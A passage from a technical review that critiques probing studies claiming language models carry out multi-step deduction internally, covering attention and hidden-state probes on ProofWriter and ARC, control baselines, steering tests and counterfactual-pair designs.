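| 4 | 95.12 | 62.38 | 44.83 | 48.14 | 47.39 | 93.34 | 96.22 |
| 8 | 92.19 | 63.31 | 27.39 | 40.09 | 54.67 | 83.75 | 96.44 |
| 12 | 90.53 | 51.64 | 26.23 | 32.70 | 49.75 | 77.58 | 93.45 |
| 16 | 89.55 | 49.79 | 17.18 | 21.07 | 44.43 | 77.85 | 89.31 |
| 20 | 88.38 | 47.40 | 11.10 | 15.84 | 48.74 | 79.99 | 94.11 |
| 24 | 86.13 | 48.40 | 9.39 | 17.33 | 51.77 | 80.32 | 94.42 |

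At depth 1, the probe can predict height by telling facts from rules, since the facts have height 0 and the one rule has height 1. Hou and colleagues took the high scores on height to mean that the probe can easily determine the order of the reasoning steps, but a high score at depth 1 doesn't require that. Suppose the theory contains "Erin is cold" and "If someone is cold then they are rough", and the query is "Erin is rough". Both sentences have already been identified as useful, so the second classifier only has to tell the fact from the rule, which it can do from the word "if". Statement type is the easiest target in the earlier ranking, since it doesn't require matching words between sentences.

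The untrained baseline is a partial defence, because with four or more statements, a random network's attention was of little use for predicting height, with scores between 44 and 55. LLaMA must therefore have learned something that makes facts and rules look different in its attention. But any model trained on English learns to treat "Erin is cold" and "if someone is cold" differently, so outperforming a network with random weights doesn't show that LLaMA learned to reason. A better control would be to apply the same classifier to the statements outside the proof. If it distinguished facts from rules equally well there, the height scores would have no particular connection with the proof.

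With only two statements, even the random network scored 100. The normalised score is then (100 − 100)/(100 − 100), which is undefined, although the paper reports it as 100 for both versions of LLaMA. A random network has not learned what "if" means, so its attention must have reflected some other difference between the two sentences, perhaps their length or position.

That leaves only the usefulness scores to show whether the probe can find the proof in the theory, and these are much weaker. With 24 statements, they fell to 9.39 for the model with four examples and 17.33 for the fine-tuned one. If two statements out of twenty are useful, a classifier that calls all of them useless gets a macro-F1 of about 47. The probe did only a little better on theories of that size, with a macro-F1 of 53.24 with four examples and 55.73 after fine-tuning.

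The two stages don't contribute independently to the recovery of a tree. As the paper itself sets out, the probability of the tree is the product of two terms:

$$P(G \mid A) = P(V \mid A) \cdot P(G \mid V, A)$$

where $A$ is the reduced attention, $V$ the set of useful statements and $G$ the tree. A high second term is of little help when the first is low. The team says that it detected the tree for most examples, but in the larger theories the probe mostly failed to find which statements belonged to it, and it ordered them well only after receiving the correct set.

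The fine-tuned model answered all of these problems correctly, whatever the size of the theory. If it did so by deduction, it had to select the right fact and the right rule from 24 statements, and the probe largely failed to detect that selection. This could happen in at least two ways. Averaging over heads may hide the selection, since a single head that gives half its attention to the right rule adds only 1/64 to the average over LLaMA's 32 heads. Hou and colleagues list this averaging among their limitations. Or the model may have combined the fact and the rule at some token within the theory, so that the question's tokens didn't have to attend to both. The low score is therefore poor evidence against reasoning, but it also means the model's perfect accuracy can't support the claim that the probe found the model's method.

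At depth 0, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 81.72% to 100% but lowered the usefulness score from 57.21 to 49.08.

Without fine-tuning, LLaMA's accuracy was also fragile. On depth-1 problems, it was 49.61% with no solved examples in the prompt, 78.33% with four and 52.96% with eight, where guessing would give about 50%. (The 78.33% comes from an appendix and is lower than every figure in the table above, a difference the paper does not explain.) A model whose accuracy drops to nearly chance when its prompt contains four more examples may not have a stable procedure for the probe to find.

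### Science questions and the order of the layers

The results on ARC reverse the pattern in ProofWriter. From LLaMA's attention weights, the probe identified the useful statements almost perfectly, scoring 97.49 at depth 1 and 96.49 at depth 2, but LLaMA answered only 56.32% and 55.41% of the questions correctly. The height scores were 61.73 and 53.40. Selecting the useful statements may have been so easy because a science question often shares vocabulary with the statements that answer it.

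The ARC trees at depth 2 are the only ones in the LLaMA experiments with more than one step above the bottom level, and they had the lowest height score. There were also few of them. The annotated subset has about 1,000 questions, and the team merged its training and test portions to have enough data.

Hou and colleagues then gave the probe more and more of LLaMA's layers, as they had with GPT-2, to see when each part of the tree becomes recoverable. On ProofWriter, the usefulness score levelled off at layer 2, while the height score rose until the middle layers. Statements at height 0 were recoverable from layer 2, and those at height 1 only from later layers. They took this as evidence that LLaMA first selects the useful statements and then reasons with them. Results on ARC were similar.

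The order fits that account, but at depth 1 it means only that useful facts become recognisable before useful rules do, which could happen for other reasons. A fact such as "Erin is cold" shares a name with the query "Erin is rough", so a head that matches words could mark it almost immediately, along with other facts about Erin. The model may take longer to recognise a rule as relevant because the rule is a longer sentence with two clauses. The probe for a given layer also receives all the layers below it, so a gradual rise could partly reflect the additional data. Connecting layers with steps takes a different kind of study, such as *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), which traced in a small transformer an algorithm that climbs a tree by one level per layer.

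### Accuracy and robustness

If the probe detects reasoning, the model should be more accurate where the probe scores higher. To test this, Hou and colleagues drew between 64 and 128 ProofWriter problems at random, computed LLaMA's accuracy and both probe scores on them, and repeated this 2,048 times. Accuracy correlated with the height score at 0.71 and with the usefulness score at 0.27. (The paper multiplies these by 100, giving 71.13 and 27.42.) The two probe scores were almost uncorrelated with each other.

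A correlation of 0.71 is substantial, and something besides theory size seems to link the height score to accuracy. Accuracy and height scores both tend to fall as statements are added, so samples with many large theories should score lower on both. But the usefulness score falls even more steeply with size, and it correlates only weakly with accuracy.

It is unclear what that is. If height at depth 1 means the difference between a fact and a rule, the result may mean that LLaMA answers better when its attention distinguishes the two more clearly. That would be unsurprising, because a model that misparses the prompt will probably answer the query wrongly too. The same would be true of a model that reasons, so the correlation doesn't favour either explanation by much. However, the correlation is weaker for the stage that finds the proof's statements, which is odd if the model is reasoning.

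The robustness test used the same kind of samples. In each problem, the team negated one useless statement by putting "That" before it and "is false" after it, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10% in samples with height scores below 0.7 and rose by around 4% in samples with high scores. The team concluded that predictions are more reliable where the model encodes the correct tree. The fall supports this conclusion, but the rise is peculiar, because a model that ignored irrelevant sentences would show no change.

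### Several orders for one proof

The restriction to depth 1 was deliberate. In the appendix that supplies the running example, Hou and colleagues point out that one can derive "Erin is white" from the three sentences in more than one way. One can start from the fact and apply the rules in turn, as forward chaining does, or first combine the two rules into the link cold → white and then apply it to Erin.

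Both routes are valid and use the same three sentences, but in a different order. The first puts the fact at the bottom of the tree, while the second combines the two rules first and adds the fact at the end. The dataset's annotation gives only the first order, so a model that took the second would get a low height score for a valid deduction. The team wrote that they did not know which order the model uses and left such problems out.

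This careful decision avoided scoring the model against an arbitrary standard, but it also removed almost all of the multi-step reasoning. The probe was not tested on any of the 14,868 problems of depth 2 or more in the team's cleaned version of ProofWriter's test set. For LLaMA on ProofWriter, the evidence for "multi-step reasoning" therefore comes entirely from problems that take one step or none.

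A probe that orders the given sentences can't resolve the ambiguity, because its training labels must already specify the right order. The intermediate results help distinguish the two routes, since only the first derives "Erin is rough" and only the second derives cold → white as a general rule. To find out which of these results a model produces, if either, researchers have to look for statements that are not in the prompt.

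## Recovering a proof graph from hidden states

Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to find grammar in hidden states. Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree that joins each word to the word it depends on, and count the steps between two words as their distance. As *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains, Hewitt and Manning looked for a linear map $B$ under which distances between hidden states match distances in the tree. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), which reuses the method, gives the distance between words *u* and *v* as

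$$d_B(u,v) = \lVert B(h_u - h_v) \rVert^2$$

A standard algorithm then predicts the tree by joining all the words at the lowest total distance. According to *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), this worked particularly well on BERT and ELMo, another early language model, compared with baselines that had only the words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether such probes find abstract grammar or rely on statistical cues, which was still unclear.

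In *From Chains to DAGs*, posted in January 2026, Zhong, He and Mesgarani replaced the syntax tree with a proof. They call their method Reasoning DAG Probing. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of arrows without loops. They later expanded the paper under the title *LLMs Think with DAGs*.

Their graphs come from ProofWriter's proofs but leave out the rules as nodes. An arrow runs from each statement that a rule needs to the statement that the rule yields, so the running example becomes:

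Erin is cold → Erin is rough → Erin is white

Unlike Hou and colleagues' trees, these graphs contain the intermediate conclusion.

A longer example from the paper has fourteen facts about four people, nine rules and the query "Fiona is nice". One fact is that Fiona is cold. Cold people are green, green people are young, and people who are green and young are smart. Smart people are red, and people who are green and red are nice, so Fiona is nice. The proof has six statements and seven arrows, because "Fiona is green" leads directly to three others: that she is young, smart and nice.

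### One statement at a time

The team ran the model separately for each statement in a proof. The input was the whole theory, a line break and that one statement, without the query. For the running example there would be three runs, ending in "Erin is cold", "Erin is rough" and "Erin is white". They then averaged the hidden states at a given layer over the tokens of the final statement *v*:

$$z_v = \frac{1}{|v|} \sum_{t \in v} h_t$$

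The statement comes last, so these hidden states can draw on everything in the theory.

Three probes read $z_v$, each of them a single weighted sum with its own weights $w$. They predict these properties:

- **Depth** is a statement's position on the way to the final conclusion. If $L(v)$ is the length of the longest path from *v* to the conclusion, depth is the largest $L$ in the graph minus $L(v)$.
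- **Distance** is the length of the longest path between two statements, and is undefined if neither leads to the other.
- **Adjacency** is 1 if an arrow joins two statements in either direction, and 0 otherwise.

The depth probe computes $w \cdot z_v$. In training it sees pairs of statements from the same graph whose depths differ by one, with *u* the deeper, and minimises

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(w \cdot z_u - w \cdot z_v)}\right)$$

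which is small when the deeper statement has the higher score. The other two probes start from the absolute difference between two averaged states, taken number by number. The distance probe predicts $w \cdot |z_u - z_v|$ directly, and the adjacency probe turns the same kind of sum into a probability.

Fiona's proof shows why the team chose the longest path. "Fiona is green" is one arrow away from "Fiona is nice", but the rule behind that arrow also requires her to be red, which takes three more conclusions to establish. The longest path has four arrows, so "Fiona is green" gets depth 1, just above the stated fact.

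This target is odd because depth is defined by the final conclusion, and the model has not been told which conclusion that is. Its hidden states can reflect how far a statement lies from the facts. In both examples, ordering statements by depth gives the same result as ordering them by distance from the facts. The two orders differ when a proof needs a stated fact only in its last step, because that fact has a high depth even though no rule has to be applied to establish it.

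The separate runs also limit what the adjacency probe can detect. When the model reads "Erin is rough", it has not read "Erin is white", so the probe can't be detecting a link the model computed between those two sentences and must instead compare their places in the theory. In a simple chain, both distance and adjacency follow from depth, so the three good scores may partly measure the same thing.

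### Rebuilding the graph

To turn the predictions into a graph, Zhong and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Take the statement with the highest predicted depth as the final conclusion.
2. Point every possible arrow from the shallower statement to the deeper one, which rules out loops.
3. For each statement except the conclusion, keep the outgoing arrow with the highest adjacency probability.
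4. Add any other arrow whose predicted distance is below one threshold and whose adjacency probability is above another.

They chose the thresholds on development problems and scored the recovered graph by the F1 of its arrows. Strict distance thresholds did badly because a valid arrow can join two statements even when the longest path between them is several steps, as with the arrow from "green" to "nice".

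In one test problem, the arrows decoded from the first layer of Qwen3-14B were mostly wrong. At layer 22 of 40, the procedure recovered four of the six correct arrows and put the statements in nearly perfect order. The graph got slightly worse in later layers.

Much of Fiona's proof graph can be recovered from the order of its statements. If we put the six statements in the right order and join each to the next, we get five of the seven arrows and no wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.83. This procedure starts with the right statements, so it skips the selection step at which Hou and colleagues' probe largely failed in larger theories.

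### Layers, model sizes and other tasks

Most of the experiments used Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The scores for depth and distance are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when they agree completely. In Qwen3-14B, all three probes improved quickly over the early layers, did best across a broad band of middle layers, and declined slightly towards the end.

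When the results were split by depth, the depth probe's error on shallow statements was lowest in earlier layers, and its error on deeper statements was lowest in later ones. Arrows between statements at very different depths also became recoverable in later layers than arrows between statements at similar depths. We would expect roughly this pattern if a transformer worked through a proof over successive layers, but we would also expect it if the layers combined links between rules without checking whether any fact started the chain.

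Larger models gave better scores, though the gains levelled off at around eight billion parameters. Training for reasoning mattered much less, and the versions of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions or to reason did only slightly better than the base model. Zhong and colleagues suggest that large-scale pretraining produces the structure and that later training mainly affects what the model writes. If they are right, the probe is a poor measure of whatever reasoning training improves.

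The pattern across layers was similar in four models from other families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It also held on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where GPT-5 mini extracted the graphs from worked solutions. Scores were generally higher on GSM8K than on ProofWriter, and two of the baselines also scored higher.

### What the controls exclude

The team ran the first three comparisons in this table but not the last two.

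| Comparison | What changes | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | The model reads the statement without the theory | The statement's own wording gives away its place |
| Bag of words | Features of the vocabulary replace the hidden states | The choice of words is enough |
| Shuffled labels | The correct depths, distances and adjacencies are permuted | The probe would fit any labels |
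| Control task | Each word gets a fixed random label | The probe succeeds by memorising words |
| Untrained baseline | The network has random weights | The input and the architecture are enough |

The real probes clearly beat the three baselines. The baselines recovered some signal when the model read only the statement, less from a bag of words, and almost none when the labels were shuffled. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the structure "cannot be explained by shallow textual features or label artifacts".

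That goes too far, because none of the three baselines can compare the statement with the theory. The first doesn't include the theory. In the bag of words, if the features are simple counts, the theory adds the same amount to the score of every statement in a graph, so it doesn't affect how the statements compare. Shuffling removes any relation between the labels and the text, including any link with matching words. A model that recorded the theory and marked where the statement's words occurred in it could therefore beat all three baselines without deriving anything.

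In the running example, such a record would be enough for a probe to learn the right order, because the three statements match the text in different ways. "Erin is cold" repeats a sentence of the theory, "rough" occurs once as a conclusion and once as a condition, and "white" occurs only as a conclusion. In the earlier ranking of targets, position in a chain was one of the labels that depend on the rules alone.

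Fiona's proof is harder to recover by matching words, because each of the five attributes she doesn't start with appears in the rules both as a conclusion and as a condition. Matching therefore identifies only the stated fact. Putting that fact first and the rest in random order would give an average Spearman correlation of 0.43. Doing much better requires counting the links from "cold" onwards, which a single weighted sum can't do unless the network has already done most of the counting. High scores on graphs like this one would be real evidence that the model composes links. But the study has no baseline for word matching, so we can't tell how much of its average score comes from such graphs.

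#### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The part-of-speech scores quoted earlier give the linear probe a selectivity of 26.0 and the probe with one more layer only 4.5.

The control task for syntax trees randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. On the first layer of ELMo, a probe with a hidden layer found the correct attachment for 92.3% of words and the arbitrary one for 93.0%. Its selectivity, the first figure minus the second, was therefore −0.7. For parts of speech, making the probes much smaller raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, while dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably raise it.

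Pimentel and colleagues object to how these control tasks are built. Every word must keep one label, so "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and the best solution is to memorise each word's label. The control may therefore be too unlike language to be a fair comparison.

Memorising words is a minor concern for Reasoning DAG Probing. ProofWriter generates its theories at random, so "rough" may be near the start of one proof and at the end of the next, and the statement-only baseline confirms that the words alone help little. A more useful control would target word matching between the statement and the theory. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similarly targeted control. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often,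 so position is a possible shortcut, and one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes score higher than this control by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For proof graphs, one could shuffle depths only among statements whose words match the theory in the same way.

#### The untrained baseline

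Hewitt and Liang also ran their probes on an untrained network that mixed ELMo's word vectors at random. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the ELMo layer. They inferred that the probe relied less on recognising individual words when it was run on the ELMo layer, a difference that the accuracies alone would not have shown.

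Without such a baseline for Qwen3, we don't know how much of the proof-graph score comes from training. Even a wide gap between Qwen3's score and the baseline would not show that the model carried out the proof, because training also produces heads that reliably match repeated words.

### True statements, supplied as text

The researchers had to write "Erin is rough" into the prompt to obtain a hidden state for it. The model could then check the statement against rule 1, which takes some inference but is easier than arriving at the statement unprompted. This doesn't show whether the model represents that Erin is rough when asked only whether she is white. In a maths problem that asks how old Jayden is, the statements whose hidden states the method compares even include the answer, "Jayden is 4 years old now".

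Every probed statement also comes from a valid proof and is therefore true, so the probe never has to tell a provable statement from an unprovable one. In the running example, "Erin is kind" relates to rules 3 and 4 as "Erin is rough" relates to rules 1 and 2, but it can't be proved because no fact makes Erin young. A network that linked the rules without checking the facts would still place "Erin is kind" one step before "Erin is tall". The probe could learn just as well from that network and score just as high, because neither statement is in the data.

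The probe's success is still informative. If the hidden state for "Fiona is red" reliably falls between those for "Fiona is smart" and "Fiona is nice", the model has organised the theory in a way that would be useful for deduction. It may have done so by deducing each fact about Fiona, but the probe would give the same result if the model had only encoded a conditional order, in which being red comes after being smart for anyone who is smart.

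### Perfect separation with a confounded label

A probe's score can be very misleading when its label coincides with another property of the data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (June 2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues asked whether Qwen3-14B has separate representations for deduction (working out what must follow), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (looking for the best explanation). They took 250 problems of each kind, but each kind came from a different dataset: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, the challenge set of ARC for induction and αNLI for abduction.

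A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32. In a plot, the three kinds formed separate clusters. A second probe, trained to predict the dataset, also scored 100% because the two sets of labels were the same.

The team then predicted each hidden state from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, subtracted the prediction, and retrained the probe. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

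The conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Since dataset and reasoning type coincide, subtracting everything linearly predictable from the dataset also subtracts everything linearly predictable from the reasoning type. The probe would therefore have dropped to chance even if Qwen3 had a dedicated representation of deduction. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder version, which keeps the dataset information, to future work.

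Their other checks rule out only a little more. When they kept just the two datasets with four answer options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. Differences in subject matter, vocabulary, style or reasoning type could also explain the result. (They also report that the number of options alone predicts the type with 33.3% accuracy, which is puzzling because a feature that picks out one of three equal classes should allow about 67%.) The study does establish that the perfect score was no evidence for separate kinds of reasoning, because telling the datasets apart was enough to get it.

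Format in this sense can't explain the proof-graph results, since all the statements in a ProofWriter proof share one theory and similar phrasing. The nearest equivalent is whether a statement already appears in the theory, which separates the facts at the start of a proof from everything derived later. The study also weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that the rise in probe performance from early to middle layers is a sign that the model builds up the structure of a proof progressively. The reasoning-type probe also improved over the layers, even though its label was equivalent to the name of a dataset. Such a rise may mean only that information from earlier in the prompt takes several layers to reach the position where the probe reads it.

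### Correct answers and steering

Like Hou and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues checked whether problems with higher probe scores were more often answered correctly. They gave Qwen3 the theory and the query, let it write up to 1,024 tokens, and compared the probe scores for problems it got right, got wrong or did not finish. In an early version of the paper, they described good recovery as closely tied to success, but in a later version they called the differences modest. Scores were slightly higher on average for correct answers, but the groups overlapped heavily, and they concluded that a recoverable graph is not sufficient for a correct answer. A close match between scores and correctness was perhaps never likely, because the scores came from the separate runs without the query.

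They found a stronger association during generation. As versions of Qwen3-4B wrote out their solutions, the team reconstructed the graph at successive points and compared its F1 with the share of problems solved so far. The two curves had similar shapes, but F1 rose earlier, most clearly on ProofWriter. The model may be organising the proof before it answers. However, a model further along in a correct solution has also written out more of the proof, and a probe can find it in that text.

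Neither comparison shows that the graph affects the answer. The early version acknowledged that probes measure "linear accessibility of structural information rather than causal necessity". The revision added a steering test, in which the team changed the hidden states and watched what the model wrote next.

The researchers interrupted Qwen3-4B partway through a solution and located the proof's statements in the text so far. To steer the model, they kept the probes fixed and calculated a small change to the hidden states at layer 21 that would bring the predicted depths, distances and adjacencies closer to the correct graph. They then rebuilt the model's memory of the text from the altered states and let it continue, repeating this at several points in some settings. Without steering, 47 of 363 continuations (13%) were correct. In the three steered settings, 63, 71 and 73 were correct (17%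 to 20%).

Zhong and colleagues argue that steering makes the pattern their probes decode relevant to behaviour, in answer to the charge that the probes merely decode it. The steering test does go beyond probing, since it shows that something about the altered states helped the model. But they compared steering only with no steering, and did not try random changes of the same size or changes calculated from the wrong graph.

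A random control matters here because 316 of the unsteered continuations were wrong and only 47 were right, so a disturbance that merely altered some outcomes could produce more gains than losses. Sahoo and colleagues did include random directions when they steered Qwen3-14B from one supposed reasoning type towards another, on at most 15 problems it had previously got wrong. The targeted direction recovered 40.0% of the answers and the random ones 31.7% on average, and five of the twenty random directions did at least as well as the targeted one. This shows that a model can recover a fair number of answers when steered in a random direction, but the sample is far too small to show that direction is irrelevant, and their intervention was different from the one here.

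Another difficulty is that the researchers calculated each change from the correct graph of the problem the model was solving, and that graph encodes part of the solution, including which statement is the final conclusion and which statements lead to it. A wrong-graph control would address this by using a graph with the same statements but misplaced arrows. If the gain disappeared, we would know that the content of the graph mattered and that the model can use such information when someone supplies it. We would still not know whether the model had worked out the same information for itself in the 47 continuations that succeeded without help.

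## Keeping the rules and changing the facts

In the earlier ranking of probe targets, provability was the only label that changed when "Erin is cold" became "Erin is young". Experimenters can test for this by keeping the rules and the query, changing a fact so that a different answer follows, and checking whether the probe's output changes too. Hou and colleagues' robustness test instead negated a statement outside the proof, which left the correct answer unchanged.

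### A pair of prompts with opposite answers

Two prompts form a counterfactual pair if they have the same rules and query but different facts, so that different conclusions follow. In the running example, rules 1 to 4 stay fixed. The fact is either "Erin is cold" or "Erin is young", and the query is either "Erin is white" or "Erin is tall". This gives four prompts with the following answers:

| | Query: Erin is white | Query: Erin is tall |
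|---|---|---|
| Fact: Erin is cold | true | false |
| Fact: Erin is young | false | true |

Each column is a counterfactual pair. (The example illustrates the design and is not a published result.)

Every row and every column contains one "true" and one "false", so neither the fact nor the query predicts the answer on its own. Adding up separate evidence from the two doesn't work either. Suppose a readout gives each fact a score *s* and each query a score *t*, and answers "true" when the sum is positive. To get all four prompts right, it would need

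$$s(\text{cold}) + t(\text{white}) > 0, \qquad s(\text{young}) + t(\text{tall}) > 0$$

$$s(\text{cold}) + t(\text{tall}) < 0, \qquad s(\text{young}) + t(\text{white}) < 0$$

The two sums in the first line have the same total as the two in the second, and that total can't be both positive and negative. The readout can therefore get at most three of the four right. To get all four, something has to combine the fact with the query.

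A readout that depends only on the rules and the query does worse. It gives the same output for both prompts in a column, but the correct answers differ, so it gets exactly one of each pair right and scores 50%. A relevance detector is one such readout. For the query "Erin is white", it selects rules 1 and 2 whether Erin is cold or young.

The share of pairs in which both answers are right is more informative than ordinary accuracy. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right, so a score near zero is a sign that the readout gives both members the same answer. Ordinary accuracy can hide this. If a probe gets a share *m* of the pairs wholly right and gives one answer to both members of every other pair, its accuracy is

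$$m + \frac{1 - m}{2} = \frac{1 + m}{2}$$

An accuracy of 80% could therefore mean that the probe's output follows the fact in only 60% of pairs.

### Other cues that could give the answer away

A carelessly built dataset would let a probe pass this test for the wrong reasons. The design needs at least these precautions:

- **Random words.** If "white" were provable more often than "tall" across the dataset, the query word alone would help, so each problem should assign its attribute words at random.
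- **Shuffled statements.** The order of the facts and rules should vary, since otherwise the chain that applies to Erin might always come first.
- **Matched length.** The two prompts should contain the same number of tokens. The two chains should also be equally long, as they are in the running example, so that the depth of the proof doesn't depend on which fact is present.
- **New rule graphs for testing.** With a fixed set of rules, a probe could simply memorise the four answers in the table. The training and test problems should therefore have different rule graphs, and renaming the attributes doesn't make a graph new.
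- **Pair scoring.** Both members of a pair should belong to the same side of the split, and the probe should get credit only when it is right about both.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, took several of these precautions. They trained small transformers from scratch on logic problems whose symbols they drew at random from a vocabulary of 150. They shuffled the facts, the rules and the conditions within each rule. They also trained on one type of rule graph, in which a program picks the conditions and conclusions at random, and tested on others, including one in which the program builds the rules in successive levels. An eight-layer model trained in the ordinary way to answer "provable" or "unprovable" scored 87.9% on new problems of the first type but only 56.8% on problems with levels, although the proofs were no deeper.

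Their study also shows how hard it is to remove cues by editing problems. To discourage shortcuts, they gave each training problem a partner with the opposite answer, usually by removing rules or facts and adding others to compensate. The number of rules whose conclusion is the query correlated with provability at 0.486 in the original problems, −0.270 in the edited partners, and 0.131 in the combined data. Most other correlations came closer to zero. However, as Vompa and Tammet point out, a transformer might learn to tell original problems from edited ones and apply the appropriate statistics to each. Swapping "cold" for "young" avoids this problem if the experimenter generates both prompts in the same way, because then neither is an edited version of the other.

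If the dataset contains only simple chains like those in the table, a probe could still use a shortcut despite all these precautions. It could check whether the fact and the query belong to the same chain in the premise graph, ignoring direction. It would get all four prompts right, but it would also answer "true" if the fact were "Erin is white" and the query "Erin is cold", which does not follow. The dataset therefore needs some queries that are earlier in the chain than the fact, and some rules with two conditions of which the facts satisfy only one.

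### Deleting the fact

A related test deletes "Erin is cold" without replacing it. Only the four rules remain, and they imply nothing about Erin. If a probe trained on ordinary problems still returns the chain cold → rough → white, its output doesn't depend on the fact from which the proof starts.

Zhong and colleagues' method would need some changes for this test. Their procedure keeps at least one arrow out of every statement except the conclusion, so it never returns an empty graph. We would instead have to check whether the predicted depths still put "Erin is cold", "Erin is rough" and "Erin is white" in that order. They also end each prompt with the statement being probed, so probing "Erin is cold" would put the deleted fact back into the prompt. Phrasing the statements as questions would avoid this.

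If the probe still recovers the chain after the deletion, then recovering the chain doesn't distinguish a problem that has a proof from one that doesn't. This result wouldn't show that the model failed to reason, because a model reasoning correctly by backward chaining would visit the same chain before it found that no fact makes Erin cold and answered "false". Its activations might well contain a trace of that search.

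In some settings a model even needs the chain to give a good answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) presents a benchmark of 274 hand-checked problems with missing information. It sorts responses into five kinds, from silently inventing the missing premise to asking for it, and ranks asking or giving a conditional answer above a general refusal. "Erin is white if she is cold" would be a conditional answer to our problem. Under the closed-world assumption the answer is "false", but it isn't a mistake for the model to compose cold → white.

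A better target for the probe is whether the intermediate conclusion, "Erin is rough", is established. After the deletion, "rough" may still be a step in a search, but it is no longer true of Erin, so the probe's output should change whichever direction the model searches in. The experimenter would have to train the probe on both established and unestablished statements, including some that occur in an abandoned search. Otherwise it might learn to detect only that a statement came up in the search.

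The experimenter also has to delete the right fact. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) defines a missing-premise problem as one that had a single valid answer until an essential premise was removed. This definition needs adjusting for closed-world problems, which always have a single answer. For these, a fact is essential if every proof of the query uses it. ProofWriter lists every proof, so a program can check this. Researchers working on other kinds of problem have to use rougher methods. For example, *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) removes one sentence containing a number from a problem and asks a language model whether the rest can still be solved.

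Deleting a redundant fact is a useful control because it should leave the answer and at least one proof intact. In *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, Bao and Fu (2025) make the same comparison for rules, removing either an essential or a redundant rule from a chain of inferences.

Deletion shortens the prompt, so a probe might respond to the change in length. Replacing "Erin is cold" with "Bob is cold" comes closer to avoiding this problem and also makes the test harder. The word "cold" still links the fact to rule 1, but it now follows that Bob is rough and white, and nothing follows about Erin. A network that matched attributes without tracking whom they describe would still connect "cold" to "white" and might label the query true.

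### Minimal edits and the model's own answers

Researchers have for years made small logical edits to problems to test whether models answer correctly, without looking at activations. These tests are relevant to probing because there is little point in looking for a fact-dependent derivation in a model whose answers don't depend on the facts. If a probe is right on both the original problem and the edited one but the model isn't, the probe may be working out something that the model didn't, or the model may have failed to use something it had worked out.

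Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022), in *RobustLR*, took problems in the style of RuleTaker and made minimal changes to a rule that the proof needs. They used the open-world answers "true", "false" and "unknown". Some of their edits add a second condition to the rule and then vary the facts. In Erin's case, one edited rule would be "If someone is cold and round then they are rough". If the theory says only that she is cold, the answer to whether she is rough is "unknown". If it also says that she is round, the answer is "true". If it says instead that she is cold and not round, the answer is still "unknown". The first two theories form a counterfactual pair, and a model can't get both right merely by noticing that "cold" occurs in the fact and in the rule.

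The team fine-tuned RoBERTa and several sizes of T5, two families of language model from before 2021, on similar problems. They gave GPT-3 solved examples instead of fine-tuning it. The fine-tuned models solved new problems from their training distribution almost perfectly but were inconsistent on the edited ones. Negation caused the most trouble. The largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, did better than the smaller ones but worse than people.

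*RobustLR*'s scoring is more lenient than pair scoring. Sanyal and colleagues calculated an F1 over each original theory together with all its edits, weighting each answer by how often it is the correct one. A classifier that never used the facts could get five of the seven versions in the "and" set right by answering "true" for the original rule and "unknown" for every edited one. Its weighted F1 would be about 0.65, even though it would fail every pair of versions with the same rule and query but different answers.

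Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, automated the editing for longer and more natural problems. They took existing problems in symbolic form, changed a single operator (for example "or" to "and", or "less than" to "greater than"), had a solver calculate the new answer, and had a language model reword the sentence to match. They compared edits that change the correct answer with edits that preserve it, to control for the effect of changing the text at all.

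On FOLIO, a set of problems in ordinary English, edits that preserved the answer changed the accuracy of seven open models by less than six percentage points in either direction. Edits that changed the answer lowered accuracy for all seven, and by more than 20 points for five of them. After these edits, the models still gave the original answer, which was now wrong, in 16% to 42% of cases, depending on the model. On a second set, about the order of objects in a row, the effects were smaller, and the largest drop was 13 points.

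Ignoring the premises is only one of several reasons a model may give the same answer after such an edit. FOLIO is public, so the model may have seen the original problem and its answer in training. The edited problem may also be harder. Thatikonda and colleagues suggest this explanation for Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy on FOLIO fell by 22.67 points although it kept the original answer less often than any other model. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that models usually kept their old reasoning when minimal changes made a familiar riddle or logic puzzle trivial, but that test deliberately uses familiar puzzles, whereas a newly generated theory about Erin has no published answer for the model to remember.

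*Beyond Surface Forms* also gives a good reason to score by pair. Edits that preserved the answer hardly changed Gemma3-27B's accuracy on FOLIO, which went from 81.20% to 82.05% after one edit. But the model's answers to 16.18% of the edited problems switched between right and wrong, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the total.

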